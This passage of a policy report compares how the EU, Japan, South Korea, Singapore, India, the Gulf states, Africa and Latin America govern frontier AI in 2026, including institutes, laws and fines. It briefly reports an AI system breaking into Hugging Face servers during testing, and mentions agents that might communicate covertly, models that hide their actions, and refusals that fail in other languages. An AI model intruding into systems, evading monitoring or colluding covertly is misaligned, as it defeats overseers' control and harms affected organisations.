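The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can also send the Office formal alerts about dangerous models.

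These powers have gaps. No developer needs permission before releasing a model, and those with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market. The companies could argue that this exemption covers the break-ins of summer 2026, which happened during tests. It could also cover some of the private work on successor models that worried the British institute's directors.

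The Office may also lack staff. *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (Centre for Future Generations, 2024) found that the Office had neither a head for its AI safety unit nor a chief scientist more than 100 days after its launch. Britain's taskforce had recruited well-known researchers within 81 days. The think tank suggested that the Office focus on enforcing the law and leave the science to a new institution.

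### Law compared with advice

| Body | Who runs it | Known funding | What it can require of a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Industry ministry | C$50 million over five years; C$50 million for expansion promised in 2026 | Nothing |
| INESIA, France | Economy ministry's business directorate and the defence and security secretariat | €13.5 million for Inria's related programme | Nothing |
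| AISI Deutschland | Interior and digital ministries | Undecided | Nothing |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | €46.5 million to start | Documents, access, safety measures, withdrawal from the market |

Anthropic's Mythos allows the best direct comparison between the advisory approach and the EU's legal one, and the advisory approach did better. Britain tested Mythos in April 2026 by agreement with Anthropic. The Decoder reported in *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* that in June the EU was still seeking access to frontier models for cybersecurity tests, and that neither the EU nor the companies had confirmed any cooperation. The comparison isn't quite fair to the law, however, because the Commission's powers did not begin until August and Anthropic had kept Mythos off the open market.

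German experts worry that legal power could make companies less open. Pralle and colleagues warn that a developer may refuse to show an unreleased model to an institute staffed by the Bundesnetzagentur, for fear that the agency will pass what it learns to Brussels. They suggest that the institute share only general findings with regulators. That would protect its access, but officials who found a dangerous flaw in a particular model could not tell the authority able to act on it.

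In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) considers a similar problem the most important. An institute can expose a danger without anyone having to act on it, and a company can advertise that a government tested its model without revealing the results. He argues that Germany should decide in advance which authority must respond when the institute discovers a serious threat.

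The law may also work better than goodwill after a serious incident, because the Code gives companies only days to report one. Those deadlines could help explain the early warnings that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commission in the summer.

France and Germany are trying to combine the two approaches. INESIA's plan includes testing tools for the 16 or more French authorities that enforce the AI Act. In Bonn on 17 July, the two governments agreed that their institutes would work together on evaluating advanced models and help strengthen the AI Office's expertise. The Office would then have better evidence for using its powers, and companies would find it harder to ignore the institutes' findings. But Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* noted that the declaration named no specific projects or funding.

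## How did Japan, South Korea and Singapore take up the concern?

Japan, South Korea and Singapore each set up an AI safety institute in 2024, before France or Germany did. None of these institutes can give orders to developers. South Korea has since put a binding AI law into effect, and in November 2026 Japan's government decided that guidance was no longer enough and began drafting penalties.

### Japan's preference for guidance

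Japan first approached AI governance through diplomacy, launching the Hiroshima AI Process while it chaired the G7 in 2023. The process produced voluntary principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Japan then set up the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024.

J-AISI mostly writes guidance for companies. One of its two main guides covers what to check in an AI system, and the other explains red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Many companies lacked the expertise to turn the guides into tests, so in September 2025 the institute released free software with test data. In January 2026 it published a booklet on AI incidents, which treats some as inevitable and focuses on limiting the damage.

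The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety broadly, covering safety, fairness, privacy, security against outside attack, and transparency. This definition would include a biased hiring tool or a hacked chatbot, but it does not mention AI systems acting outside human direction.

Japanese politicians wanted a larger AI safety institute, partly because they distrusted foreign products. In November 2025 the government planned to expand the staff from about 30 to about 100 and set aside ¥8.8 billion (roughly US$55 million) for the institute and other measures. The new staff would check foreign models for backdoors (hidden ways for an intruder to get in) and for features that could manipulate users' political views, according to The Japan News' *AI Safety Agency to Triple Staff to Bolster Defenses Against ‘Backdoors’* (2025). A month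 later, the draft of the country's first AI Basic Plan called for the staff to double "immediately" (Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025)).

At the end of March 2026, J-AISI still had about 30 people, some of them part-time. By J-AISI's count, the British institute had about 200 and the American one about 60. J-AISI blamed its small size on a shortage of specialists and limits on public-sector pay. Twelve ministries and agencies and five technical organisations take part in the institute, each with its own rules for handling information, and J-AISI admitted that this makes it hard to act quickly. Its executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo.

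The free software did not make J-AISI comparable to the British institute. Companies can use the software to check products against the guides, but testing whether a frontier model can break into a network requires practice networks and people who know how to attack them. On 31 March 2026, one week before Anthropic announced Mythos, J-AISI listed evaluating frontier AI misuse among its future tasks.

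Japan's parliament passed the AI Act in May 2025, mainly to promote AI. Article 16 allows the government to investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and to advise the companies involved, but not to punish anyone. That December, the Cabinet approved the first Basic Plan, which aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world".

In February 2026 two Japanese ministries proposed that operators build human decisions into AI agents, for example by getting a customer's consent before an agent sells them something expensive. The Japan News' *AI Agents Should Consult Humans, Say New Rules from Japanese Govt* (2026) reported that the guidelines carry no penalties. The ministries wanted to prevent malfunctions and misuse, a concern more about reliability than about agents that resist correction.

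### Mythos and the turn to cyber defence

Japan's government held its first interagency meeting on AI-related cyber risks about six weeks after the Mythos announcement. Ministers there adopted Project YATA-Shield, a package that urged infrastructure operators, government agencies and software vendors to strengthen their defences with advanced AI tools, as Sakamaki (2026) reported in *Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats*. The government started with a working group for the financial sector and intends to extend what it learns to other industries.

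YATA-Shield put more responsibility on the organisations that hackers might attack than on the companies whose AI models might help the hackers. British ministers had made the same choice in April.

In late April, a subcommittee of Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed penalties for AI companies that refused to report to the government. According to Asia Today's *日자민, AI법 벌칙 검토*, the subcommittee was worried about deepfakes and about foreign image generators that copy Japanese anime and manga characters. Mythos had appeared two weeks earlier but does not seem to have influenced the proposal.

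Mythos did affect the Basic Plan, which the Cabinet revised on 14 July, only seven months after adopting it. The Nation linked the early revision to rapid progress in AI, including the arrival of Mythos. The new version (Government of Japan's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan*, 2026) sorts the dangers of AI agents into three groups:

- technical risks, such as large-scale failures caused by a chain of malfunctions
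- social risks, such as job losses and confusion about who is responsible
- national security risks, such as cyberattacks that an AI system plans, carries out and corrects by itself

The plan commits the government to using frontier AI to search its own critical systems for weaknesses and to having J-AISI evaluate how good models are at hacking. It also commits ministries to a continuing review of the AI Act. The phrase "loss of control" does not appear in the plan. The plan mentions that "AI creating AI" has become possible but lists it as a technical advance, whereas the British institute's directors treated the same development as a reason to warn their prime minister.

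The defensive measures depend on models built by others, and the plan warns against relying too heavily on any one country or company. Washington had shown the risk a month earlier by cutting off foreign access to Mythos. Japan's response is to develop its own AI for particular industries and for robots. This may help its economy, but models built for industries such as shipbuilding will not find the flaws in bank software that Mythos finds.

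### Penalties after the break-ins

The Cabinet approved the revised plan one week before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The plan therefore shows what worried Japanese officials after Mythos but before the summer's incidents, and those worries had changed by autumn.

A Cabinet Office working group on Japan's AI Act first met on 28 October and had an outline by 18 November. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026), the group still considered it inappropriate to regulate AI development and use as such, or to cover every AI risk in one law. It wanted legal duties only for powerful models that could cause serious disruption in Japan if people misused them for cyberattacks or terrorism, or if the models behaved unexpectedly. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover deepfakes and copyright, which the ruling party had cited in April as reasons for penalties.

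Japan's AI strategy panel presented its outline of a bill on 27 November. The bill would require providers to make their models refuse questions about cyberattack methods or building biological weapons, and to stop their models from intruding unexpectedly into other companies' servers, according to Sina's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), which cites the Japanese news agency Kyodo. The Hugging Face incident was an intrusion of this kind.

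The bill would work in stages:

1. The government recommends a correction to a provider whose safeguards it considers inadequate.
2. If the provider ignores the recommendation without good reason, the government issues an order.
3. If the provider disobeys the order, it faces a penalty. Refusing a demand for information would also be punishable.

Japan could therefore punish a company for defying the government but not for releasing an unsafe model. The working group had a practical reason to start with information, because some companies, which it did not name, had declined to cooperate with investigations under the existing Act.

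The fines may be small. The newspaper Nikkei reported a maximum of ¥100 million (about US$627,000), although the official text gives no figure (Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras*, 2026). The EU's maximum is far higher. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the apparent targets. For them, an embarrassing public order in a large market might matter more than the fine.

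Six companies gave the working group their views. Anthropic's Japanese branch said voluntary measures were insufficient and supported government oversight of the most advanced developers. It also asked that one evaluation and one report satisfy several countries. Google advised against a rigid approach and opposed any duties before a model's release. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried about trade secrets and about rules that would bind local companies but not foreign ones. The outline meets most of these requests. It covers foreign services with enough users in Japan, protects trade secrets, and aims for consistency with other countries' laws.

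Undecided questions include the level of capability at which the duties begin, how quickly companies must report incidents, and whether officials may inspect their premises. J-AISI could take on the technical side of investigations, which would give it a role in enforcement for the first time. The Act still has no penalties. The government plans to consult the public and send the bill to parliament in 2027.

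### Why Japan did not sign in Paris

On the evening of 9 November, during this review, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi joined President Macron's meeting on AI security by video. She said cutting-edge AI brought new security challenges, "such as its use in cyberattacks and loss of control", as Jiji Press (2026) put it in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*. She called international cooperation indispensable, but her government then declined to join the text the meeting produced.

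The text was undemanding. Its supporters backed independent evaluations of models, better incident reporting and clearer responsibilities. Developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, and evaluations were to cover loss of control. Seven companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

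Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, said the next day that Japan was still considering its response and should not prejudge any particular approach. Takaichi had already said that countries shared the goal of safe frontier AI but could reach it in various ways, including different forms of oversight, in a statement reprinted in full in ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026).

The timing supports Kihara's explanation. The working group on the AI Act was due to discuss its first draft two days after the Paris meeting, and a promise of independent evaluation would have settled a question the group had not yet answered. None of the five elements in its later outline requires such evaluation, although a larger role for J-AISI could lead to it. Japan also had little time to study the French proposal because the invitation arrived only late in the previous week.

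Two other motives are plausible, though no Japanese official has confirmed either. Japan has its own framework to promote, the Hiroshima AI Process, which Takaichi recommended at the meeting. She also announced that Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon. Endorsing a French alternative would do little for either goal.

The other possible motive is deference to the United States, but Japan's reluctance in November is weak evidence of it. The United States had refused to support a French proposal for a G7 group to test advanced AI and share information about incidents. The French digital minister's account, in UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), suggests that the other six members, including Japan, might have agreed on a joint statement if the United States had not objected.

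Takaichi may have attended for domestic political reasons. Critics had attacked her for missing a late-evening video call of G7 leaders on 2 October, and the French meeting began even later, at ten at night Tokyo time (Jiji Press' *高市首相、ＡＩ対応で国際連携呼び掛け*, 2026). Kihara said she took part because it was important to explain Japan's views. Whatever her reasons, she named loss of control as a security problem, which her government's plan had not done four months earlier.

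### South Korea's law and its institute

In November 2024, South Korea opened the institute it had promised at the Seoul summit inside ETRI, a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. The science ministry said at the time that the new institute would deal with the technical limits of AI, human misuse and loss of control, so the concern was part of its official purpose from the start.

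To avoid frightening companies, the institute stresses that it is not a regulator. The science ministry regulates AI under the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Twenty-four companies, universities and other organisations joined a consortium to work with the institute.

Most of the Act sorts AI by use, as the EU's first draft did. "High-impact" systems, such as those that help decide on loans or medical treatment, carry extra duties, and companies must label AI-generated content. A separate article covers models whose training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers of these models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. They must also run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry.

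Enforcement of Korea's Act is light. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation and fine it up to 30 million won, around US$20,000, if it disobeys. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Act is legally binding, but in practice it resembles the Japanese proposal, since in both countries a developer that neglects safety would normally face a penalty only after defying an order.

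Korean industry complained anyway, though mostly about parts of the law other than its safety duties. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, a Korean organisation that supports start-ups, only 2% of AI start-ups said they had a proper plan for complying. Start-ups rarely train models on the scale that triggers the safety duties, but the law's labelling rules may apply to nearly all of them.

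Members of parliament responded to both kinds of pressure by introducing nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026). One would remove the labelling requirement when AI has only corrected a picture's colours or filled in a background. Another would confirm that developers may train models on non-personal data.

Other bills would make the law stricter. On 25 June, nearly a month before OpenAI's disclosure, Kim Hyun of the governing Democratic Party and 11 colleagues proposed that companies define in advance what an AI agent is allowed to do and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. On 3 August, Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and his co-sponsors proposed that the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. They argued that the Act, then seven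 months old, had only general rules for high-impact AI and no adequate system for dangerous models or cyber threats.

Politicians from rival parties had identified the same gap within six weeks, and the earlier of their two bills cannot have been a reaction to the break-ins. The bills show interest but do not amount to policy, and members of parliament often introduce bills that never pass.

### Singapore between two powers

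Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre, an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. The government had already been publishing testing tools for two years. AI Verify, released in 2022, helps companies check their systems against principles such as fairness and robustness. Project Moonshot, released in 2024, combines standard tests with red teaming to check large language models. Both are free, so companies in other countries can use them as easily as those in Singapore.

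The institute specialises in testing that the big laboratories tend to neglect. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but accept it in Malay or Korean. Singapore and Japan led a joint exercise on this problem for the Network, and a later exercise covered AI agents. Singapore also runs an international red-teaming challenge. In January 2026 J-AISI brought private Japanese security companies to the challenge so they could learn how other countries attack a model.

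For most of this period Singapore has relied on voluntary frameworks. In January 2026 it published one for AI agents, which advises companies to limit an agent's access to tools and data, decide which steps need a person's approval, and keep people accountable for what the agent does. The advice resembles Japan's February 2026 guidelines. Following Singapore's framework would reduce the harm from an agent that escapes control, even if a company was thinking only about ordinary mistakes.

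Singapore's diplomacy is more unusual. It hosted the meeting that led to the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 list of research priorities that both American and Chinese scientists helped write. It also joined the September 2026 call for international oversight. Two months later, Singapore, Japan and South Korea signed the San Francisco Declaration, an American-led agreement to protect AI technology and its supply chains from hostile actors.

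That agreement uses the word "security" broadly. Its signatories promised to prevent the theft of sensitive technology, which has little to do with whether the technology is safe. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*, many observers saw the agreement as a bloc against China, although a person familiar with it pointed out that the text does not single out any country. The neutral wording presumably made it easier for Singapore to sign.

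As a small state that trades with both the United States and China, Singapore benefits from being useful to each, and it can do so by offering free tools and a neutral meeting place. This position would be harder to maintain if either government asked Singapore to choose a side, for example if Washington made access to a frontier model conditional on keeping Chinese researchers away from the model.

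### Taiwan, outside the room

Taiwan is central to chipmaking but has no official part in these discussions, because few governments recognise it as a state. It did not endorse the Bletchley Declaration. The ten members of the Network listed by Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) include Kenya but not Taiwan, so Taiwanese testers do not take part when the institutes compare their methods. Taiwan's digital ministry opened a centre for evaluating AI products in 2023, and its legislature passed an AI Basic Act in December 2025. The law sets out principles such as human autonomy, security and accountability, and gives the digital ministry the task of sorting AI risks into categories.

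### Is it mostly about hacking and reliability?

Observers sometimes claim that East Asian governments worry more about cyberattacks and unreliable products than about loss of control. The four levels of awareness help test this claim, because a government can name a danger without spending anything on it.

| | Level 1: heard of the risk | Level 2: accepted it officially | Level 3: built an institution | Level 4: changed law or conduct |
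|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Prime minister names loss of control, November 2026 | Endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts; stayed out of the Paris text of 2026 | J-AISI, about 30 staff in March 2026 | Penalties drafted but not passed |
| South Korea | Bills on AI agents and dangerous models, summer 2026 | Co-hosted the Seoul summit; loss of control is in its institute's founding purpose | Institute inside ETRI | Duties in force since January 2026, with small fines and a grace period |
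| Singapore | Framework for AI agents, January 2026 | Endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts; joined the September 2026 call | Institute at a university | Mainly voluntary frameworks |
| Taiwan | Little official discussion of loss of control | Outside the summits | Centre for evaluating AI products | Basic law made up mostly of principles |

Ministers from Japan, South Korea and Singapore all endorsed the Seoul statement of May 2024, including its passage on loss of control. They acknowledged the risk in writing more than two years before Takaichi mentioned it in Paris.

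Japan's spending and staffing support the claim much better. YATA-Shield and J-AISI's new tasks after Mythos were about hacking, and J-AISI's older guides were about reliable products. Japan's ambitions also support the claim. Two days before the panel presented its penalties, the government revealed that it would formally aim to become the leading AI nation after the United States and China (Jiji Press' *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China*, 2026). That goal gives Japan reason to prefer risks it can manage by building better products.

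Since the summer, the distinction has become harder to draw. The Japanese bill would treat it as a failure of the provider's safeguards if an AI system broke into a server by itself, as well as if it helped a human hacker. In October the communications ministry began revising the AI guidelines again, this time to set out measures such as giving agents the fewest permissions they need and stopping them when they behave abnormally (日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版*, 2026). An engineer worried about loss of control would ask for the same two measures, at least for today's agents. The measures would help less against a model able to hide what it was doing, and neither J-AISI's guides nor the draft bill requires anyone to test for that ability.

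Countries outside East Asia also emphasize hacking. The safety chapter of Canada's 2026 strategy also leaves out loss of control, and Germany founded its institute because of Mythos. South Korea, by contrast, included loss of control in its institute's stated purpose in 2024.

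## How has the concern been received in India, the Gulf states, Africa and Latin America?

In East Asia, governments mostly argue about which dangers of AI to deal with first. In India, Africa and Latin America, many people also ask whether the dangers of frontier AI are their concern, and whether measures to reduce those dangers would leave poorer countries further behind.

### A rich countries' worry?

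The objection starts with harm that people can already see. Governments such as Kenya's and Brazil's have to deal with faked recordings at election time, fraud against people who bank by phone, and the loss of call-centre jobs, while loss of control is a forecast about machines that a few foreign companies are building. Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that talk of human extinction draws money and attention away from people whom existing systems harm.

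The objection applies even more strongly to the proposed remedies. If only trusted users may have the most capable models, someone has to decide whom to trust, and so far an American company or the American government has made that decision. When Washington cut off foreign access to Mythos in June 2026, the fifteen partner countries lost access that other countries had never had. A limit on further development could also preserve the present distribution of computing power, most of which the countries proposing the limit already have.

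Local safety advocates accept much of this description but conclude that dependence is a reason to learn about AI's dangers, because the people who depend on a technology bear its failures and have the least say over it. In Free Press Journal's *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents*, the Mumbai lawyer Prashant Mali said that India may not build frontier models, "but India can certainly become the victim of one". A country that imports its AI can't repair a faulty model, has little influence over how the developer tests it, and may have few experts to call when it fails.

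The two sides could agree on a policy, since a government can buy processors and also hire people to test models. India has promised to do both.

### India puts computing power first

India announced its AI safety institute in January 2025, along with access to more than 18,000 AI processors (IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025)). The processors have arrived much faster than the institute. The subsidised national pool had passed 38,000 by February 2026, according to Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), and 45,000 by June, according to Mint's *AI governance*. The IT ministry advertised for a director of the institute only in May 2026, and in October officials still described its formal creation as yet to happen.

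India's AI Safety Institute is to have a small hub in the government and "spokes" in universities, companies and other organisations. IndiaAI, which runs the national AI programme, invited applications from prospective partners in 2025. Each chosen partner sets up a cell, and the hub assigns it work. This arrangement saves money and uses experts where they already are, but scattered cells may find it harder than a single laboratory to win a developer's trust and get early access to a model. Participants in a consultation on the institute agreed that it should not have regulatory powers (Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute*).

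The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) list "Innovation over Restraint" as one of seven principles, meaning that responsible innovation should take priority over caution when other things are equal. The guidelines say that India does not need a separate AI law. They rely on existing laws on data, consumer protection and crime to cover many of the risks, with regulators such as the central bank enforcing them in their own fields and companies following voluntary standards.

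The committee nevertheless listed loss of control among six categories of risk. It warned that AI agents might develop covert ways of communicating and make security problems worse by cooperating. It wanted people to review critical decisions before an AI system could cause harm. For systems that act too fast for human review, such as those used in automated share trading, the committee suggested circuit breakers that stop them automatically. It also proposed a national database where companies could report AI incidents without fear of penalties.

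These safeguards apply to AI in use in India. They would not help much against a model that escapes from a developer's test abroad, and India has no body able to examine such a model before release. The safety projects under way when the committee wrote covered topics such as bias, privacy and making AI decisions easier to explain.

### India's change of tone

Indian officials began to speak differently about AI safety after the break-ins of summer 2026. On 7 October Sudeep Shrivastava, the chief operating officer of the national AI programme, cited Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face as reasons for proper regulation. The American and Chinese presidents had just agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety incidents. Shrivastava objected that safety rules should not come from those two countries alone (Ayush, 2026, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*).

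The next day the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the "time has come for AI regulation" and promised a consultation paper within a month. He was speaking at the launch of a World Bank report that advised poorer countries to rely first on voluntary standards and existing laws, much as India had been doing. The ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said times had changed since the report was written and that people now described existential risks "far more explicitly" (Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*).

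The consultation paper had still not appeared on 6 December. The ministry cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason for the delay, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Officials may want to cover dangers they had not considered in October. But AI models will keep changing, so the same reason could justify a delay of any length.

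India's wish for a say in the rules is also an argument for finishing the institute. In the Hindustan Times article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, Rudra Chaudhuri, of an initiative linked to the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, wrote that India has a seat in most of the forums writing AI standards, but "a voice without evidence carries little weight". He wants the institute to test whether models are safe in Indian languages and whether the armed forces can trust what they buy. At the event where Shrivastava spoke, the computer scientist Mayank Vatsa complained that India had not yet produced any AI safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models.

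### The Gulf states can afford to build

The fear of being shut out takes a different form in the Gulf, where governments can pay for computing power on a scale that India and Africa cannot. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 and American partners announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

The United Arab Emirates has also endorsed warnings about control of AI, in the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement. Two Emirati developers, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, joined the commitments that AI companies made in Seoul.

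These promises are compatible with the building programme because none of them limits the number or size of data centres. They concern what developers do with their models, and much of the Abu Dhabi campus is for American companies. If one of those companies had to delay a release, the Emirates would still own the buildings and the power supply.

The Emirates also have a commercial reason to appear careful. They need American permission to import the best AI chips, and Washington mainly worries that China will obtain the technology. Supporting international safety texts probably still helps the Emirates present themselves as a responsible host. Emirati leaders may also sincerely fear loss of control, since AI use is unusually common in their country, but it is impossible to tell from their signatures which motive matters more.

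A country that hosts data centres could require companies to report incidents at them, or cut their electricity in an emergency. Most middle powers lack this power because the machines are not on their territory. Enforcing such a rule against an important American customer would be much better evidence of concern than another declaration.

### An African definition of AI safety

African researchers have tried to widen the subject to include the harms their governments already face. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, treat AI safety as a matter of serious threats to "the security of both humanity and the environment", including lost jobs, discrimination and pollution as well as existential risks.

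They take their three groups of risk from the 2025 edition of Bengio's international report and fill them with African examples:

- **Malicious use:** Police in Uganda say facial recognition helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists fear its use against the opposition. In Ghana, fraudsters use deepfakes to pose as relatives and ask for money by phone.
- **Malfunction:** Tools trained mostly on American and European data may work badly elsewhere, and a power cut can stop a medical system in the middle of a diagnosis.
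- **Systemic risks:** Chatbots threaten the outsourced office work on which Kenya and Ghana have built an industry. Discarded computer hardware adds to the waste that informal recyclers handle in places such as Accra.

The African agenda also uses the phrase "loss of control", but with a different meaning. Segun and colleagues apply it to drones that kill civilians by accident, extremists who might seize AI weapons from an army base, and mercenaries who use AI without oversight. Most of these cases involve the wrong people controlling a machine, whereas the Seoul ministers were describing a machine that evades the people in charge of it. An African official and a British one could therefore both call for action on loss of control but want different things.

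Segun and colleagues report that only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The figure comes from a global index whose researchers stopped collecting data in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, so it covers little of how governments responded to that summit. Kenya was the only African country with evidence in all three of the index's categories: government policy, government action, and work by other organisations.

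### A continental institute and Kenya's seat

Segun and colleagues propose a single African AI safety institute that would test models developed in Africa, study the risks in the region and suggest policies. It would also try to obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models, which is difficult on a continent with about 2% of the world's data centres and less than 1% of its supercomputers.

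A shared institute makes sense because few African governments could afford one like Britain's. Access to models would be harder to secure than money. To get it, an African institute would have to offer developers something as useful as the British institute's skill in finding flaws, most promisingly its knowledge of African languages. Segun and colleagues also want tests in at least 25 African languages and a warning system that detects deepfakes and incitement in languages that the companies monitor poorly.

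They also suggest an annual African Union forum on AI safety, which could negotiate with technology companies on behalf of all 55 member states. The Union's 2024 strategy had already called for a yearly conference on the subject. Bargaining together might give African governments some of the influence that the EU gets from its single market, though the Union can't fine a company or keep its products out.

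Kenya is the only African member of the Network and joined without a safety institute of its own. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, represents it and can raise African concerns when the members compare methods. To contribute results, Kenya needs people who can run the tests, although free software from Britain, Japan and Singapore has made it cheaper to start.

### The missing 1.4 billion people

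One seat does little to represent Africa's population. In *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, Oladimeji (2026) argues from experience in Nigeria that Africa's absence makes AI less safe, as well as raising a question of fairness.

Part of the argument is technical. Developers teach a model to behave well partly by having people rate its answers, and most of those raters are Western. Oladimeji, who builds language tools for speakers of Yoruba, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, finds that models often misread how West Africans express mental distress, and so may fail to recognise that a user is in danger. Measuring how often this happens would provide stronger evidence than one developer's experience.

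The other part is political. Oladimeji argues that catastrophe could come through the slow loss of human oversight, and that this is more likely where regulators are weak and governments are already buying AI surveillance. African diplomats also negotiate AI standards at the UN with little technical support. These points bring the safety argument closer to the concerns of Nigerian officials, who tend to find existential risk remote but respond readily to the fear that foreign companies will take the profits from Nigerian data and work.

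Language can exclude people from discussions of AI safety even when they are invited to take part. *Epistemic exclusion of the Hausa language in AI safety* describes a Nigerian writer's attempt to put safety ideas on a poster for schoolchildren in the northern city of Gombe. Hausa had no words for some of the ideas, and the nearest phrases often failed to convey the meaning. The writer concluded that people who can't discuss a danger in their own language also miss the protection that the discussion is supposed to bring.

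Oladimeji wrote that the people working on AI safety in Africa "can be counted on two hands". Readers replied by naming several groups and researchers, and Oladimeji accepted that more was going on than outsiders could see. The shortage is real, but people abroad overestimate it because they don't know where to look.

### Latin America copies Europe, except for the frontier

Latin American politicians have mostly addressed AI through legislation. Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru have all drawn on the EU's AI Act, and Peru's rules are already in force. Legislators borrowed the Act's rules for banks and employers but left out most of those for frontier developers. None of the five countries has adopted or proposed the Act's computation threshold for the riskiest models, or a specific provision on loss of control.

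Brazil has gone furthest towards including them. Its main AI bill, number 2338, covers general-purpose models and systemic risk, requires reports of serious incidents and bans autonomous weapons. The Senate passed it in December 2024, and in 2026 it was awaiting a vote in the lower house. The bill would not create a safety institute, but Brazil said at the Paris summit that it would set one up with an environmental focus. Two Brazilian think tanks have proposed an advisory body for "safety and opportunities", designed for a country that mainly uses other countries' models. By mid-2026 no Latin American government was running a safety institute or belonged to the Network.

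In Argentina, interest in AI safety comes more from researchers than from the state. A group of about 200 members around the University of Buenos Aires has published work on whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning and on how to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Both are among the main technical questions about loss of control. The researchers often work in short competitions and without a permanent laboratory, so their work seldom grows into a long-term programme.

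Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil built MiJaBench, a set of harmful requests in English and Portuguese aimed at different minority groups. They found that how often a model refused could change sharply with the group being targeted. The finding matters to campaigners against discrimination because it shows bias, and to safety researchers because it exposes a gap in the safeguards and malicious users could look for others like it.

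The source of funding gives the original objection some support in Latin America. American philanthropy linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, pays for most of the region's work on catastrophic risk, so local institutions have reason to ask whether they are adopting a foreign agenda. This can make officials reluctant to act on the research even when it is sound.

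### What the two sides actually disagree about

Some of these disputes are about facts, and evidence could narrow them. Others are about what a government with little money should do first.

| Question | Fact or priority? | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI systems escape human control, and how soon? | Fact | Evaluations and incident reports |
| Do safety measures shut poorer countries out? | Fact, but it depends on the measure | Records of who lost access and why |
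| Does concern about catastrophe displace work on present harms? | Fact | Budgets and staff before and after |
| Should a ministry deal with deepfakes or loss of control first? | Priority | A political decision |

The fear of exclusion is better founded for some measures than for others. The American order on Mythos shut countries out. A requirement to test frontier models would not, because it would apply to developers, and nobody in Nigeria or Argentina trains a model near the EU's threshold. Incident reporting would give poorer countries information they now lack. A worldwide halt to frontier development is the hardest case because it would protect everyone from the same danger but leave today's leaders ahead.

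The evidence on displacement is mixed. Britain's institute stopped working on bias when it took the name "security", as the critics would have predicted. The Indian guidelines and the African agenda cover both present harms and existential or control risks, which shows that officials and researchers can address both, at least on paper. India's slow progress with its institute suggests that safety work of any kind competes for money there mainly with computing power.

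People who agree on the facts can still choose different priorities. A Kenyan minister might accept that loss of control is possible and still spend the year's budget on phone fraud, because the fraud is certain and Kenya can act against it alone. The same minister could also support duties on foreign developers, which would cost Kenya very little.

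## How worried are the public and AI researchers in different countries?

Ministers deciding whether to prioritize AI-enabled phone fraud or loss of control over AI may want to know which risks voters fear. Since 2025, pollsters have asked people in dozens of countries about AI, but mostly about its role in daily life and seldom about the dangers ministers discussed at the Bletchley summit.

### The main surveys

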